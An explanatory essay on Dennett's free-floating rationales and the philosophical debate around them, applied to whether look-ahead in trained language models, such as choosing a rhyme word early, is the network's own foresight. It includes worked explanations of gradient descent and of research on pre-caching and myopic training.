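# Free-floating rationales and whether a trained network's look-ahead is its own foresight

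## What is a free-floating rationale, and why does it bear on trained networks?

A free-floating rationale is a reason that explains why a design exists, although neither the designed thing nor the process that made it represents that reason. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) coined the term for the reasons behind products of evolution, and one of his examples was the newly hatched cuckoo. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, and almost as soon as a chick hatches, it rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It does this because a chick without rivals gets all the food its foster parents bring, but as far as anyone can tell, the chick doesn't know that. Dennett thought the reason was beyond dispute, and that the remaining question was "to what extent the rationale is the fledgling's rationale" and to what extent it floated free of any mind.

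The same question now comes up about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models. Researchers have found networks that use words or moves still to come in their computations. No programmer wrote these computations; they arose in training, which automatically adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. When such a network prepares for something several words ahead, the foresight may be its own, or training may have produced the behavior without giving the network foresight, roughly as natural selection did with the cuckoo chick.

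### Reasons that nobody represents

The term dates from Dennett (1983), *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, a paper on how students of animal behaviour may speak of animals' beliefs and purposes. Dennett used the example of the distraction display, in which the parent in certain ground-nesting bird species acts as though it had a broken wing when a predator nears the nest, and lures the predator away. In passages that Benzon (2015) quotes at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, Dennett spells out what a bird would have to think if it were a deceiver in the full sense. It would have to think that its chicks are lost if the predator finds them, that the predator will find them unless something distracts it, that the predator would chase the parent if it believed it could catch it, and that the predator would believe this if the parent seemed unable to fly. Dennett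 considered it extremely unlikely that any bird thinks this, and more likely that the bird feels an urge to do its odd dance and does it.

Yet the reasoning still helps explain the bird's behavior, even if the bird does not do the reasoning itself. The display evolved because it deceives predators, and without that fact we cannot explain why the bird performs it on just these occasions. So Dennett attributed the rationale to "the evolving genotype", the inherited design that changes over generations, rather than to the individual bird. He pointed out that people readily explain bodies this way. Nobody supposes that a moth worked out the advantage of having eyespots on its wings, but we can still use the rationale to make predictions. For example, we do not expect to find moths with eyespots where the local predators are bats rather than birds, because bats hardly use their eyes to hunt.

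Ordinary talk of "having a reason" conflates three things. There can be a reason for a design. The process that produced the design can be sensitive to that reason. And someone can represent the reason, which means having it in mind or on paper in a form that can guide what they do. Hearts, another of Dennett's examples, exist because they circulate blood. Natural selection was sensitive to this reason, in that animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, while the sound of the beat made no difference. No one represented the reason until some physiologist understood what hearts do, long after hearts first existed.

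Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, draws the same distinction by comparing a caddis fly larva's food sieve with a lobster trap. The larva builds the sieve to strain food from running water, and the two devices have similar features for similar reasons. One can look up the reasons for the lobster trap's features in a patent application, but the reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process that shaped it. Dennett adds that some features of the lobster trap may also have come from centuries of blind trial and error, in which trap-makers kept what caught lobsters without knowing why it worked. A human artefact can therefore have free-floating rationales too.

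Dennett often wrote that "Mother Nature" chose a design or had something in mind, and he said this was shorthand for natural selection. When he asked who recognised the point of the broken-wing display, if not the bird, he answered that Mother Nature did, and added, "That is to say: nobody." Animals varied, some variants left more descendants because of what their design did, and the rest disappeared. The surviving designs look like a run of clever choices because we no longer see the failures. In *The Evolution of Reasons* (2014), a later chapter that Benzon also quotes, Dennett distinguished how a thing came about ("how come?") from what it is for ("what for?"), and held that evolution starts with answers to the first question and ends up with answers to the second. He compared free-floating rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate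 them. Benzon does not accept the comparison, and regards the rationale as a concept in the observer's mind that matches a pattern in the world.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett calls the general pattern competence without comprehension, which means doing a thing well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. He traced the idea to a critic of Darwin named MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie meant this as a refutation, but Dennett took it as an accurate summary. He compared it to an insight of the mathematician Alan Turing. Before there were electronic computers, "computers" were people, many of them women with degrees in mathematics, and they knew what arithmetic was. Turing saw that the work did not require this knowledge. The next step depends only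 on the symbol being read and the current state of the person or machine calculating, so a machine that knows nothing about numbers can do arithmetic without a mistake. The cuckoo chick likewise benefits from a routine without needing to know its purpose.

Dennett later concluded from this that we should not attribute comprehension where we can explain a competence without it. But he thought comprehension comes in degrees. He wrote that as a competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to insist that it involves no comprehension at all, and he saw no principled place to draw the line between cuckoos and people, or between small children and adults. Researchers have needed long series of experiments to find out, case by case, how much an individual animal understands. An investigation of a neural network might therefore find "competence without comprehension", but we can't assume this in advance.

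### Foresight on an animal's behalf

The question of whose foresight guides an animal is much older than Darwin. In *Whether hope is in dumb animals*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas considers the objection that animals cannot hope, because hope concerns a future good and animals know only what their senses give them. He replies that a dog does not move when it sees a hare too far away but chases the hare when it is near, as if hoping to catch it. He grants that animals do not know the future, but says that instinct moves an animal towards something future "as though it foresaw the future", because God, who planted the instinct, does foresee it.

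According to Aquinas, a human being has both the intellect that grasps a goal and the will that this intellect moves. An animal's appetite also follows from an intellect's grasp of a goal, but that intellect belongs to the author of nature. The animal perceives something present, and this leads it to seek something that is not yet there.

Cziko, in *The Emergence of Instinct*, traces this view up to the English clergyman William Paley, who used instinct as evidence for a designer. Paley's example is a butterfly that lays her eggs on a cabbage. She does not eat cabbage, but her caterpillars will, and she never knew a parent who could have taught her this. Paley concluded that the "prospection, which must be somewhere", is in the Creator and not in the animal. Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, calls instinct in this sense "intelligence by proxy".

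Paley's argument depends on the assumption that the intelligence behind an instinct "must be somewhere". The French naturalist Lamarck partly kept this assumption but placed the intelligence in ancestors, who adopted useful habits in response to their surroundings. These habits then became hereditary. Darwin at first explained instincts in a similar way. According to Cziko, he grew dissatisfied because of cases like that of a wasp that stocks a hole with grubs for larvae that will hatch after her death. She cannot know what the grubs are for, so no ancestor can have started the practice as an intelligent habit. Darwin came to explain such instincts by natural selection, which does not need the premise that Paley and Lamarck shared. Wasps that happened to provision their eggs left more young, and neither the wasps nor a Creator had to look ahead. Darwin included the young cuckoo's instinct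 among those he preferred to explain this way.

In Aquinas's account, one mind holds the reason for an instinct and foresees the future that the instinct serves. If a process without foresight replaces that mind, the reason remains but nothing foresees the future. The past has shaped the behaviour, so it suits the future only as long as the future resembles the past. Browne retells a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr that illustrates this. Female sticklebacks, which are small fish, respond to males with red bellies. In one stream system on the Olympic Peninsula, in the north-western United States, the males turned black about 8,000 years ago under pressure from predators. The females there still chose a red male over a black one five times out of six. One population proves little, but a designer who foresaw the colour change would presumably have provided for it, whereas selection could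 act only on what had already happened. Dennett called foresight "the real-time anticipatory power that Mother Nature wholly lacks" and reserved it for creatures that represent their reasons.

### Neural networks and how they are trained

An artificial neural network is a long calculation carried out by many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the result on. A large language model has billions of weights, and changing them changes what the same arrangement of units computes. At the start of training the weights are more or less random and the output is nonsense.

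Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is, and this number is the loss. For a language model the training text itself supplies the right answers. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the word which does come next in the text:

loss = −log p

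If a network gives the right word a probability of 100%, its loss is 0. At 50% the loss is about 0.69, and at 1% it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text.

The method for lowering it is gradient descent. For every weight the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, whether a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

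new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has one weight, multiplies its input by it, and should turn the input 2 into the output 6. Let the loss be the square of the error. With a weight of 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. One more step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The weight approaches 3, although 3 appears nowhere in the procedure and each step uses only the current error and slope.

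Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that it keeps changes that lower the loss without representing why they lower it. But natural selection depends on chance variations, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight at once. In addition, engineers choose the loss and the training text for their own purposes, so in that respect a trained network is more like the lobster trap than the caddis fly's sieve. They still do not design the mechanisms that form inside the network, and often do not know what these are.

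When training ends, the developers usually freeze the network's weights. A language model then produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, and a simple routine picks one and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on the longer text. The text and the network's internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between its units, change during this process, but the weights stay the same.

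Browne reports that the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought information about the world could reach an animal's behaviour only through natural selection acting on its ancestors or learning within its own life. A trained network seems to fit neither category neatly. Training resembles learning because the same network goes through it and improves. But at run time, training looks more like ancestry, because the frozen weights are already complete and nothing the network does will change them.

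### The rhyme word

Philosophers disagree about how much competence to ascribe to language models, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière, 2024) connects this disagreement with long-standing debates over neural networks as models of the mind. Look-ahead raises a more specific version of the question. Suppose someone asks a language model for the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "bell". The model might produce one plausible word after another and find a rhyme only when the line has to end. Or a representation of "well" might already be active before the line begins and influence the earlier words so that "well" fits the sentence. Researchers who examined the inside of one language model reported that it settles on a rhyme word in advance.

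The cuckoo is only a partial guide here, because the model represents the coming word, while nothing in the chick, as Dennett describes it, represents the meals to come. The model's representation is present at run time and is specific to this couplet, which need never have occurred in the training text. In this respect the model is more like Aquinas's human being than his dog, because the representation of the goal is in the same system that moves towards it. But there is also a reason to choose rhymes early at all, which is that lines prepared this way end better, and that presumably lowered the loss in training. The model could easily represent the word "well" without representing why it helps to choose it so early. In that case the reason for looking ahead is free-floating, though the model does represent the word it looks ahead to.

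There are four answers to the question of whose foresight this is:

- It is the network's. The representation of the rhyme word is inside the network and steers its output at a time when gradient descent has stopped running.
- It is training's, and the network carries out what training built into it, as the chick carries out its routine. Anyone who says this has to explain how a procedure that represents no future can have foresight to its credit, or else pass the credit on to the people who set the procedure up.
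- It belongs to both. Training would then account for the network's looking ahead at all, and the network for its choice of this word in this line.
- It is nobody's. There is a mechanism, and there is a reason why the mechanism exists, and "foresight" is a word that people carry over from their own case.

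## Are free-floating rationales real, or only a manner of speaking?

Anyone who says that hearts exist because they circulate blood, and not because they thump, assumes that natural selection favoured circulating blood over thumping. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that the theory of natural selection justifies this assumption. If nothing else justifies it, a free-floating rationale is a story that biologists tell about a trait, not a reason that helped to produce it. The same doubt would apply to neural networks, because gradient descent is as mindless as natural selection. It would then make no sense to ask whether training favoured look-ahead, meaning computation in which a representation of a possible future word, move or state affects what the system does now.

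### Fodor's argument

Fodor first published the argument in 2007 and expanded it into a book in 2010 with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. It concerns traits that always occur together. A heart that pumps also makes a noise. A polar bear's coat is white, and it also matches the bear's surroundings. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark things that move, since where it lives these are nearly always flies. The argument then goes as follows:

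1. If two traits always occur together, every animal that has one has the other, so both go with the same number of offspring.
2. To favour one of them over the other, a process would have to be sensitive to what would happen if they came apart, for example if the snow melted and the bears were still white but no longer hidden.
3. A mind can do this, because a breeder can want white bears whatever the colour of the ground. A law of nature that tied one of the two traits to success in reproduction would also do.
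4. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor thought that there were no such laws for it to follow.
5. So natural selection cannot favour one of the two traits over the other.

Many critics took Fodor to mean that there is no fact about which trait selection favoured, but he said this was a misreading. He agreed that the heart's pumping is what helps an animal survive and that biologists can discover this. He thought they discover it from physiology and their general knowledge of how animals live, with no help from the theory of natural selection. Only the stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about which trait was favoured, would rule out free-floating rationales, and Fodor disowned it.

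The philosopher Elliott Sober had already drawn a distinction that blocks it, between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property. He illustrated the distinction with a toy, a tube divided by disks with holes of different sizes. The tube contains balls, and each size of ball has its own colour. When someone holds the tube upright, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. If these are green, there has been selection of green balls, but it was selection for smallness, because size is what lets a ball through a hole. This is clear even though nobody is choosing and size always goes with colour in the toy, since a small red ball would have fallen through too.

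Biologists can often do the equivalent of painting a ball red. They compare dark and light moths on dark and light backgrounds, or offer a frog objects that only look like flies. The philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci concluded that in frogs there was selection for catching flies and, as a by-product, selection of a tendency to snap at anything that looks enough like a fly.

Fodor replied that the tube is a special case. We know its mechanism, which determines what would have happened to a red ball, whereas the theory of natural selection specifies no such mechanism. That is a fair point about how much the general theory can explain by itself, but it doesn't undermine the rationale of any particular trait. Hearts have a rationale if they spread because they pumped and not because they thumped, and Fodor accepted that there is a fact about this.

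### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Dennett thought that anyone who says eyes are for seeing has already accepted the idea of "selection for". But he conceded that the question "for what?" doesn't always have a definite answer, and he used the example of a vending machine to show why.

Dennett called the device that checks coins in an American soft-drink machine a two-bitser, because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain physical state and accepts the coin. It also accepts some worthless metal discs, and we count this as a mistake only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters. Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, and standard machines cannot distinguish the two coins. In Panama the device is right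 when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts an American quarter, although nothing inside it has changed.

If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, Dennett said, then it correctly detects even the first one it accepts. If the device came to Panama by accident, accepting that first coin does not count as correctly detecting a quarter-balboa. Looking inside the device would not settle what it detects. Even if it had a counter that still included every coin from its years in America, that would not make it a detector of American quarters once somebody had picked it for the new job.

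Dennett treated the products of evolution in the same way. A frog will swallow a lead pellet tossed at it. We can take the signal from its eye to mean "fly", in which case the signal is false, or "dark moving patch", in which case it is true and the mistake happens later in the brain. Many animals, from fish to humans, have circuits that respond to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, in a world without buildings, almost the only thing that looks like this is another animal facing you. So we could call the circuit a symmetry detector or a detector of being watched. Dennett liked the second description because it shows what the circuit is good for, but he held that where more than one reading of a function has good support, "there is no fact of the matter".

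Dennett concedes much less here than the conclusion Fodor's critics attacked. Pumping has better support than thumping as the heart's function, since an animal could live with a silent heart that pumped but not with a noisy one that didn't. Dennett doesn't say that there is nothing more to know until such comparisons run out. He can therefore call a rationale real and still admit that its boundaries are vague.

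### Does selection need the vocabulary of minds?

Dennett distinguished three "stances", which are ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing has a function and is well made for it, which is how an archaeologist who digs up a hammer head can work out the shape of the missing handle. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett took the intentional stance towards natural selection, and said that it "appreciated" reasons without representing them.

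*Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) argues that this goes a step too far. If Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps a species, that belief can only consist in the fact that the keener-sighted animals live longer and leave more young. It could be false only by accident, for example if lightning kept striking the animals with the best eyes. This might happen to a handful of them, but practically never to great numbers over many generations. So biologists never have to explain a trait by saying that Mother Nature was mistaken, in the way that we explain a crash by saying that the driver mistook the clutch for the brake. They can simply say that selection favoured good eyesight because it helped, without mentioning a belief.

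Von Bülow proposes a more modest "selection stance". It assumes only that a process keeps favouring things that have more of some quality, along with whatever furthers that quality. In evolution, the quality is reproductive success. The rationale of the broken-wing display is then a chain of facts about how each step helps bring about the next, from feigning an injury to leaving more descendants. Selection can act on these facts without anyone appreciating them. In his view, they are real if some possible creature could grasp and use them.

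He admits that some intentional language remains, since one of these facts is that a bird can lure a predator away if the predator takes it for easy prey. But the language now applies to animals, not to natural selection. He also calls his arguments persuasive rather than compelling.

Dennett had answered a similar challenge in 1987. He granted that we can describe all selection without intentional terms, but said the description would be cumbersome and would miss the pattern that lets us make predictions. This is a good reply to someone who wants to describe evolution purely in terms of physics. It is less effective against von Bülow, who keeps the pattern and gives up only the idea that something appreciates it. Dennett himself had said that nobody appreciated the point of the display.

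Benzon (2015), in *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”*, argues that free-floating rationales are redundant. Once a biologist has spotted the pattern, he says, calling it a free-floating rationale gives it an elaborate name without making anything more predictable. He suggests that such talk appeals to us because we may be using our capacity for understanding people to think about evolution or software. He compares this to using our sense of direction for tasks other than finding our way. Orators in antiquity memorised a speech by imagining a walk through a temple and leaving one point at each stop, and the illustrator Irving Geis studied large molecules by imagining a walk through them. This worked for Geis even though a molecule is not a building. Similarly, Benzon suggests, the fact that it helps to think about evolution or software as we think about people does not show that either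 has a mind.

Dennett's remark about patterns and prediction comes closest to an answer here too, but how good an answer it is depends on what "the pattern" includes. If the pattern is only that certain birds flutter about when a predator comes near the nest, the rationale adds something, because it lets us predict that they won't do this where predators would ignore an injured adult. The rationale adds nothing if the pattern already includes the costs and benefits that made the behaviour spread. Benzon himself says that a proper explanation needs these costs and benefits, so his objection counts against the term more than against the facts Dennett used it for.

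### Ringen, Bennett and the question of degree

In 1993 two other philosophers, Ringen and Jonathan Bennett, criticised Dennett. Ringen held that biologists can establish what selection favoured without treating selection as if it had a mind. Bennett held that we can establish what an animal has in mind without knowing how it evolved. Dennett replied to both in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993). He observed that if they were both right, the theory of evolution and the theory of mind could do without each other. He thought they were both wrong, and that the two fields use the same kind of explanation.

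Ringen argued that a system with real purposes will respond suitably to new circumstances, and that we can predict its response from its purposes, whereas selection can only filter the variants that happen to turn up. Dennett agreed about selection but denied that anything meets Ringen's standard. Some engineers are so set in their habits that they miss designs that are obviously right in hindsight, he argued, and even brilliant engineers miss some. He compared a system that always tracks good reasons to a frictionless bearing, an ideal that real things approach more or less closely.

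Ringen and Dennett also disagreed about a kind of snail whose parasite castrates it. Ringen thought that principles of good design predict the snails' response. Dennett replied that the snails may or may not evolve the ideal response. If they don't, both they and the parasite may die out, or the two may persist in a half-stable cycle. A rationale can explain a trait that exists, but it can't guarantee that the trait will appear. Likewise, showing that look-ahead would lower a network's loss doesn't show that the network looks ahead.

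Bennett's criticism was friendlier and more constructive. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he points out that people attributed thoughts to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He argues that they could do so because the evidence lies in how an animal deals with its surroundings. His "unity condition" allows us to attribute a goal only if it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. An animal that runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to many different cues meets this condition if the only thing these episodes share is that they tend to get it food. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical does not, even if this brings it food, because the chemical alone explains the waving.

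The same approach makes sense of error. Suppose an animal snaps at a piece of windblown bark. If it catches flies in several other ways and otherwise ignores bark, we have grounds for saying it mistook the bark for a fly. The two-bitser has no such range of behaviour, so Bennett concludes that we needn't say it makes errors, and that nothing follows from this about animals. He does use evolution to explain why we may expect an animal that has run and climbed for its food to dig for it next time, but the animal's own learning could explain this equally well.

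Dennett answered that he had picked a very simple machine so that nobody would argue about the verdict. He wanted his opponents to show what new principle comes in with more complicated cases, and he did not think Bennett had found one. One theorist may see a unifying goal where another sees shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. Dennett agreed, however, that either evolution or learning could support the prediction about digging. A practical advantage of Bennett's condition is that one can apply it by watching what a system does under varied conditions, without first settling its history.

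### Having a reason and giving one

So far the critics have mostly asked whether selection needs a mind. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, asks whether animals have reasons. He accepts that animals are purposive, because their lives can succeed or fail at continuing. But he thinks Dennett conflates different senses of "reason". There are reasons why a chemical bond forms, though the molecules have no reason for forming it. A chess player has a reason for moving a threatened piece: to avoid losing it. And there is a reason to care about the piece, because keeping it helps win the game and winning matters in the player's life.

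According to Rouse, all that is at stake for an animal is whether its life and lineage continue, and it makes no difference how they do. He infers that nothing in the animal's life distinguishes a reason from what it is a reason for. He cites a disagreement between two philosophers about a prairie dog that dives into its hole at the shadow of a child's kite. Robert Cummins said it had mistaken the shadow for a predator, while John Haugeland said we could just as well call it easily spooked. In Rouse's account, people are different because they take part in many practices with different aims, from farming to games, and have to reconcile them by talking. In doing so, they single out particular reasons, which they can then act on and give to others.

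Dennett thus holds that there are reasons for what an animal does, although only people, as far as we know, act from reasons and give them. Rouse holds that animals have no distinct reasons, because these arise only with a practice of giving them. Dennett could reply, as Rouse notes, that although people were the first to make reasons explicit, they can now truly say that cuckoos and moths had reasons all along. On this view, these animals would have been intelligible in this way even if no human had ever lived. Rouse answers that biologists' models isolate one contribution to reproduction at a time and hold the rest fixed. He grants that the models pick out real patterns, but thinks the division into separate reasons comes from the biologists' purposes. This claim is stronger than it needs to be, because a division we make for our own purposes can still get the causes right, as it does with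 pumping and thumping. But he gives a good reason for caution about very fine-grained rationales, where different ways of dividing up the same animal may work equally well.

### What training adds to the dispute

The same applies to a network that writes the second line of a couplet. We might say that training favoured looking ahead to the rhyme, or that it favoured remembering which phrases usually work well after a line that ends in "bell". The two may produce the same predictions on the training text. Suppose one network looks ahead, another has only memorised phrases, and both give the right final word a probability of 50%. Both then have a loss of about 0.69 at that word, so the loss gives no reason to rank one above the other.

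Researchers can still find out which kind of mechanism a network contains by asking for a couplet that no stored phrase fits. The memorising network might now give the right word a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6, while the one that looks ahead stays near 0.69. Researchers can also change the internal activity that seems to represent "well" and see whether the rest of the line changes to suit another word. Under Bennett's condition, the activity may be no more than a reflex if it always leads to the same stock phrase. If it leads to many different sentences that share only their preparation for the chosen word, then "looking ahead" describes something that a list of phrases would leave out.

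Why training produced the mechanism is a separate question, and on this question a network is easier to study than an animal. Von Bülow applies his selection stance to genetic algorithms, programs that breed solutions to a problem by mutation and selection. The stance extends naturally to gradient descent, where low loss is the favoured quality. Engineers wrote the formula for the loss and know exactly how training works. The data, the starting weights and the step size determine how every weight will change, and how it would have changed if the text had been different. Fodor accepted that a known mechanism settles such questions in Sober's tube, so his objection has little force against training.

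Engineers can also repeat the training with one pressure removed, which biologists can rarely do with evolution. In myopic training, for example, errors at later words cannot change the computation at earlier ones. If look-ahead then doesn't develop, or is much weaker, that is strong evidence that errors at later words helped produce it in the original network. That look-ahead would then have a free-floating rationale in Dennett's sense. The network would look ahead because doing so reduces later errors, although gradient descent never represented that reason. If look-ahead develops anyway, the pressure from later errors was not needed, and there must be another explanation.

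Even with the loss written down, however, researchers still have to discover what each structure inside the network does to lower it, if anything. The formula −log p depends on the probability of the next word and contains no term for rhymes or plans. It corresponds to reproductive success in evolution. Some structures may not help at all and may exist only as by-products, like the sound of the heart. Rerunning the training myopically doesn't identify these by-products, because it changes the pressure on the whole network at once, and comparing the two networks can't by itself show what one group of units is for.

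Developers may also put a finished network to a use it wasn't trained for. Dennett's reasoning about Panama implies that a structure inside the network could then acquire a new function even if none of the weights changed. If two descriptions of a structure fit the training equally well and lead us to expect the same result from every test and rerun, he would say there is nothing left to discover about which is right.

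## How does training produce a network that looks ahead?

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the current weights, a batch of training text and the slope of the loss, so the process has no foresight. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare it to the motion of an object under a force. The slope pushes the network's weights until they settle at values where the loss is low.

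Training can produce a network that looks ahead because the training texts are already complete. Suppose a network can predict the ninth word of a sentence well only if it has worked something out at the third word. The training procedure has both words, so it can calculate the error at the ninth, trace it back to the numbers at the third that contributed to it, and adjust the weights that produced those numbers. When the trained network runs on a new sentence, the same weights do the same work at the third word, before the ninth exists.

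### How a later error changes an earlier computation

Most language models are transformers, networks that run the same layers, with the same weights, at every position in a text. At each position, the layers produce internal numbers called hidden states, and the last of these are used to predict the next token. A mechanism called attention lets the layers also use hidden states from earlier positions. They can't use those from later positions, because the network could then copy the token it has to predict.

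Information passes only forwards through a text, but gradients pass backwards. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) explains that a network in training processes all the positions in a text together, and that the representation at one position receives gradient information from the predictions of all the tokens that follow.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out the mathematics. Let ℓ1 be the loss at the first position, ℓ2 the loss at the second, and so on. The total loss for a text of n positions is

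L = ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓn

Now pretend that each position has its own copy of the weights: θ1 for the first position, θ2 for the second, and so on. The loss at position 3 depends on θ3 directly. It also depends on θ1 and θ2, because position 3 reads the hidden states that they produced. It does not depend on θ4. In reality all the copies are one set of weights, so the slope of the total loss is the sum of the slopes for the copies. For a text of three positions, that is

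slope of L = (∂ℓ1/∂θ1 + ∂ℓ2/∂θ2 + ∂ℓ3/∂θ3) + (∂ℓ2/∂θ1 + ∂ℓ3/∂θ1 + ∂ℓ3/∂θ2)

Here ∂ℓ3/∂θ1 means the slope of the loss at position 3 with respect to the weights as position 1 uses them. The terms in the first bracket measure how each position's computation affects its own prediction. Those in the second measure how earlier computations affect later predictions, and through these terms a later error can change an earlier computation. For a text of any length, the sum runs over every pair of positions i and j with j ≥ i.

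A text of 64 positions has 64 terms that link a position to its own prediction and 2,016 that link a position to a later position's prediction. The first kind can still have more influence. Wu and colleagues measured the contribution of each kind during the training of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, and the first was consistently larger.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

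Researchers had already found that hidden states often contain information about words further on, and Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that helps only with later positions, because training rewarded doing so. In the second, called breadcrumbs, what helps to predict the next word also happens to help with later words, so the network does nothing extra for them.

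To separate the two, they used myopic training, which leaves out the second bracket. Later positions can still read whatever earlier ones computed for their own predictions, but training no longer adjusts those earlier computations to improve later predictions.

A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a position has one unit of capacity. It spends a share p on the word it must predict now and the rest, 1 − p, on preparing for the word after that. (Here p is a share of capacity, not a probability.) Let the losses be

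present loss = 1 − 0.2p

next loss = 1 − 0.5(1 − p)

total loss = 1.5 + 0.3p

The slope of the total is +0.3, so ordinary training lowers p to 0. The position then devotes everything to the next word, and the loss is 1 on the present word and 0.5 on the next. Myopic training uses only the slope of the present loss, −0.2, so it raises p to 1, where the losses are 0.8 and 1. The myopic network is better at the present word but worse overall, with a total loss of 1.8 instead of 1.5.

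If both start at p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.5, the first ordinary step takes p to 0.35 and the first myopic step takes it to 0.6. Neither procedure represents the next word as something worth preparing for. The ordinary one uses a single number, +0.3, which is positive because a unit of capacity lowers the next loss by 0.5 and the present loss by only 0.2. This difference is the reason the network prepares, and it is free-floating in Dennett's sense.

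The example becomes a case of breadcrumbs if the same work helps with both words, so that the next loss is 1 − 0.5p. Both kinds of training then raise p to 1 and end with the same total loss. Wu and colleagues therefore measured pre-caching by the difference in total loss between the two, which they called the myopia gap. The gap is 0.3 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second.

A small gap shows that a network could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular network might still do a lot of it. A second measure, the local myopia bonus, addresses this. It is how much better the present predictions could be if a network received its past hidden states from an ordinary network and spent all its own capacity on the present. In the first version of the example, the bonus is 0.2 because the present loss could fall from 1 to 0.8.

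### What Wu, Morris and Levine found

They first built an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. The network received a row of 64 random numbers. At most positions it only had to repeat the current number. At the others, chosen at random, it had to multiply each of the ten preceding numbers by ten, take the sine of each result and add up the ten sines. A small two-layer network has trouble computing ten sines at once. Computing one sine at every position and storing it for later is much easier, although a number's sine is of no use at its own position.

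The network learned to do this with ordinary training. Linear probes, simple models trained to read a quantity out of the hidden states, recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the ten preceding numbers after the second. When the sum was required at every position, the ordinary network's error was 0.0074, while the myopic network's was 1.26, the same as always answering zero.

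The ordinary network also stored sines when the sum was due at only 1% of positions. At that rate, a stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. Adjusted for how rarely the sum was due, the error was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training. So gradient descent can produce preparation that is usually wasted, as long as the preparation lowers the average loss.

Wu and colleagues got different results with ordinary language. They trained 124-million-weight versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each starting from random weights. The training text was 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from a reading-comprehension dataset.

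| Network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Present only, with past hidden states from the ordinary network | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary network and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic network got about 94% of the benefit without any pressure to prepare for later positions. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size. On longer texts, the myopic network did better than the ordinary one at the start, where it could use all its computation to predict the next word. It soon fell behind because its earlier positions had computed less that was useful to later ones.

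Arithmetic needed more preparation than prose. When the same design was trained to multiply numbers, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time on products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, and the myopic one 26%. In another test, zeros were added to numbers of up to five digits. The zeros carry no information, but a network can use their positions to do some of the calculation early. The ordinary network improved with more zeros. The myopic network's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

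To study the effect of model size, they further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights on 10 million short sequences, either in the ordinary way or myopically. The gap between the two kinds of training grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. They took this as a sign that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 experiment because all the Pythia models had already been trained in the ordinary way. The growing gap may partly reflect how much a larger model loses when further training stops maintaining what it had already learned. A larger model trained myopically from the start might have reached other solutions.

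### Later work and larger models

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a much larger model, probably because it requires training the model twice. More recent work has instead looked more closely at what in training leads a model to prepare ahead.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third source, circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful at position 40, the network may also carry it out at position 10, where it isn't useful yet. If a computation at position 50 then uses the result from position 10, this looks like preparation, even though training never rewarded the computation at position 10 for reducing later errors. Myopic training doesn't remove this effect, so Rofin and colleagues removed it by using separate weights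 for the earlier and later parts of a text. In their artificial tasks, features of no immediate use were weakest when the researchers removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing.

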